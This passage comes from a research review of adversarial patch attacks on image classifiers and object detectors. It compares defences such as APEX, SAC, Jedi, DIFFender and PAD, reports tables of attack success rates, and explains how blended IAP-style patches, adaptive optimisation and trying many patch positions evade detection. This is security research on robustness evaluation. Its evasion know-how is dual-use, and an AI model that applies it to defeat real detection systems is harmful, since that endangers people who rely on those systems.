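Wang and colleagues also designed three attacks to counter APEX. One added a loss term to reduce the number of low-confidence boxes. Another made the patch's average colour and contrast match the surrounding area after blurring. The third combined the two. Charts of the results show that APEX restored average precision to a slightly lower level against these attacks than against the ordinary attack.

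These attacks probably underestimate what a determined attacker could do. The first term counts the boxes above a threshold, and this count doesn't change when a pixel changes slightly, so the term as written provides no useful gradient. The second term matches only the mean and standard deviation of the colours, although the paper calls it a mutual information loss. None of the three formulas targets the edge map, even though the main text describes an attack on it.

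The paper also counts the extra computing time as a disadvantage for the attacker. The slowest attack took 50 seconds per round, compared with 18 for the ordinary one. Over 500 rounds, that is about seven hours instead of two and a half. The extra time offers little protection if the attacker can then reuse the patch.

### When a patch matches its surroundings

Signal dilution depends partly on which part of the image the defence analyses. A patch that closely matches the image content it covers is a harder problem, because even a crop that fits the patch exactly contains little abnormal signal.

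*Detecting Patch Adversarial Attacks with Image Residuals* measured how the signal weakens as the patch gets fainter. Its detector removes noise from an image, subtracts the cleaned version from the original and passes the difference, called the residual, to a small neural network. The tests used small patches on CIFAR-10 and masked PGD at four strengths:

| Largest change allowed in the patch | Attack success on the classifier | Clean images flagged when the detector catches 95% of attacks |
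|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 15.9% | 25.8% |
| 16/255 | 25.6% | 6.7% |
| 64/255 | 62.8% | 0.03% |
| No limit | 82.2% | 0.00% |

Fainter patches were harder to detect even though the researchers had trained the detector on changes of 8/255 and 16/255. These patches were also less likely to fool the classifier, so the attacker seemed to face a trade-off.

When Carlini and Wagner's method also minimised the patch's L2 norm, its success rate rose from 46.3% to 50.1%, and detection accuracy fell from 98.6% to 85.6%.

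The attacker's choice of position mattered even more. The detector held the adaptive version of the minimised attack to an average success rate of 22.8%, but the rate rose to 72.7% if the attacker could use the best of 40 positions. Even a low miss rate is a serious weakness when an attacker can try many positions. If a detector missed 2% of patches and each position were an independent try, an attacker with 128 positions would get past it on about 92% of images.

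*IAP* provides the most direct test of blended patches. As described earlier, it starts from the covered pixels and makes larger changes where texture hides them. Dutta and Zhang prepared patches covering 14% of the image against an undefended ResNet-50, then ran the finished images through six defences. Besides Jedi and SAC, these were Jujutsu and Digital Watermarking, which look for areas that dominate the classifier's attention, and DIFFender and DiffPAD, which use image-generating diffusion models. The table shows how often the classifier still answered "toaster":

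| Defence | Brown and colleagues | Karmon and colleagues | GDPA (partly transparent patch) | Masked PGD, 16/255 | IAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 2.7% | 3.8% | 7.4% | 11.6% | 100% |
| Jedi | 46.8% | 50.9% | 67.1% | 68.2% | 78.6% |
| Digital Watermarking | 1.4% | 54.0% | 1.3% | 79.0% | 89.8% |
| DiffPAD | 33.2% | 39.8% | 52.1% | 92.1% | 98.6% |
| DIFFender | 35.5% | 53.2% | 57.0% | 95.7% | 99.8% |
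| Jujutsu | 0.0% | 0.3% | 94.0% | 95.1% | 99.8% |

IAP succeeded every time against SAC, while the best other attack succeeded 11.6% of the time. Jedi was the most effective defence against IAP, but 78.6% of attacks still succeeded. Dutta and Zhang made all the patches without using the defences, so these aren't adaptive attacks. An attacker who optimised against a particular defence could probably do at least as well.

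Masked PGD also got past most of the defences, even though people spotted nearly all of its patches. A patch with a modest magnitude bound therefore evades much of this kind of detection without being invisible. SAC is the exception, perhaps because it was trained on patches that resemble masked PGD's noise.

Jedi's partial success may have little to do with the adversarial changes. IAP favours textured areas, where entropy is high even before the attack, so Jedi may sometimes erase the patch along with the natural texture. In the table, an attack also counts as failed if the classifier gives any answer other than "toaster", even a wrong one.

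Nobody appears to have tested APEX on patches like these. IAP isn't among its eight attacks, and none of the eight starts its patch from the pixels the patch will cover. APEX would probably struggle because blurring would weaken small pixel changes, the patch would have no strong border, and SAM would be unlikely to outline it as a separate segment. The APEX paper also reports that too much blur can hide a patch in infrared images.

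A fair test would use IAP-style patches made for people in photographs, since APEX relies on an object detector. It would also include patches optimised against APEX and printed patches. Dutta and Zhang report 70% average success with printed IAP patches, but they tested the six defences only on digital images.

### The 2025 re-evaluation

*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* compares 11 defences under common conditions, using 94 patches from 13 attacks. The patches that hide people cut average precision for people to 30.7% across 11 undefended detectors. The table shows how much eight of the defences raised average precision, and how they performed when the attacker knew about them. The paper presents the results for these adaptive attacks as a chart, so the table's last column describes them in words.

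| Defence | What it relies on | Average precision, ordinary attacks | Adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| NutNet | Generative model of normal images | 76.5% | More vulnerable than DIFFender |
| PAD | Differences in meaning between areas, with SAM | 76.1% | Largely unaffected |
| NAPGuard | Trained patch detector | 75.9% | Vulnerable |
| LGS | Gradients | 71.6% | Easily bypassed |
| SAC | Trained segmentation network | 60.9% | Easily bypassed |
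| Jedi | Entropy | 58.9% | Relatively robust |
| Zmask | Unusually strong internal features | 56.7% | Relatively robust |
| DIFFender | Diffusion model | 56.2% | Relatively robust |

Except for PAD, the defences that did best against ordinary patches became less effective when the attacker adapted. PAD, however, takes about 30 seconds per image, and in tests with printed patches it often mistook people for patches.

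The study gives three reasons why some defences remained effective. PAD uses SAM, which makes useful gradients hard to obtain. DIFFender's randomness also makes optimisation harder. Jedi and Zmask target properties that patches supposedly need, so suppressing them weakens the attack.

The first two reasons describe obstacles to one method of attack, but they don't rule out a successful patch. An attacker could get around them with random search or by making patches on another model. IAP got past DIFFender 99.8% of the time without using DIFFender's gradients. It also casts doubt on the third reason, since most of its patches got past Jedi. High entropy may be necessary for a small universal patch that hides people, but a large patch made for one image can apparently work without obviously high entropy.

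Naturalistic patches were hard to defend against in this study too. Under the GNAP attack, SAC left average precision unchanged at 73.5%, while PAD raised it to 83.2%. These patches were also much weaker than the others. Garish AdvPatch patches, for example, cut average precision to 33.9%.

Wu and colleagues attributed the difficulty of detecting naturalistic patches to fine detail that resembles the surroundings. The re-evaluation found little difference in fine detail between naturalistic and garish patches. Its proposed explanation is that naturalistic patches look unlike the ones defences are trained on. Retraining supports this explanation. After training on the study's own collection, SAC's average precision rose from 4.2% to 71.3% against a type of patch that wasn't in the collection. Ad-YOLO, another trained defence, improved only from 18.3% to 22.4%, so variety in the training data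 doesn't always help much.

Jedi did worse in *PBCAT*'s adaptive tests, where it helped against a square patch but gave almost no protection against adversarial clothing. Attack size probably explains much of the gap between the two studies. The re-evaluation used patches that cover part of a person and left attacks printed on clothes for future work. Clothing covers most of the body, so a defence that finds and erases it also erases most of the person. It also leaves little normal surface nearby for comparison, so a threshold based on the person's own statistics may treat the adversarial pattern as normal.
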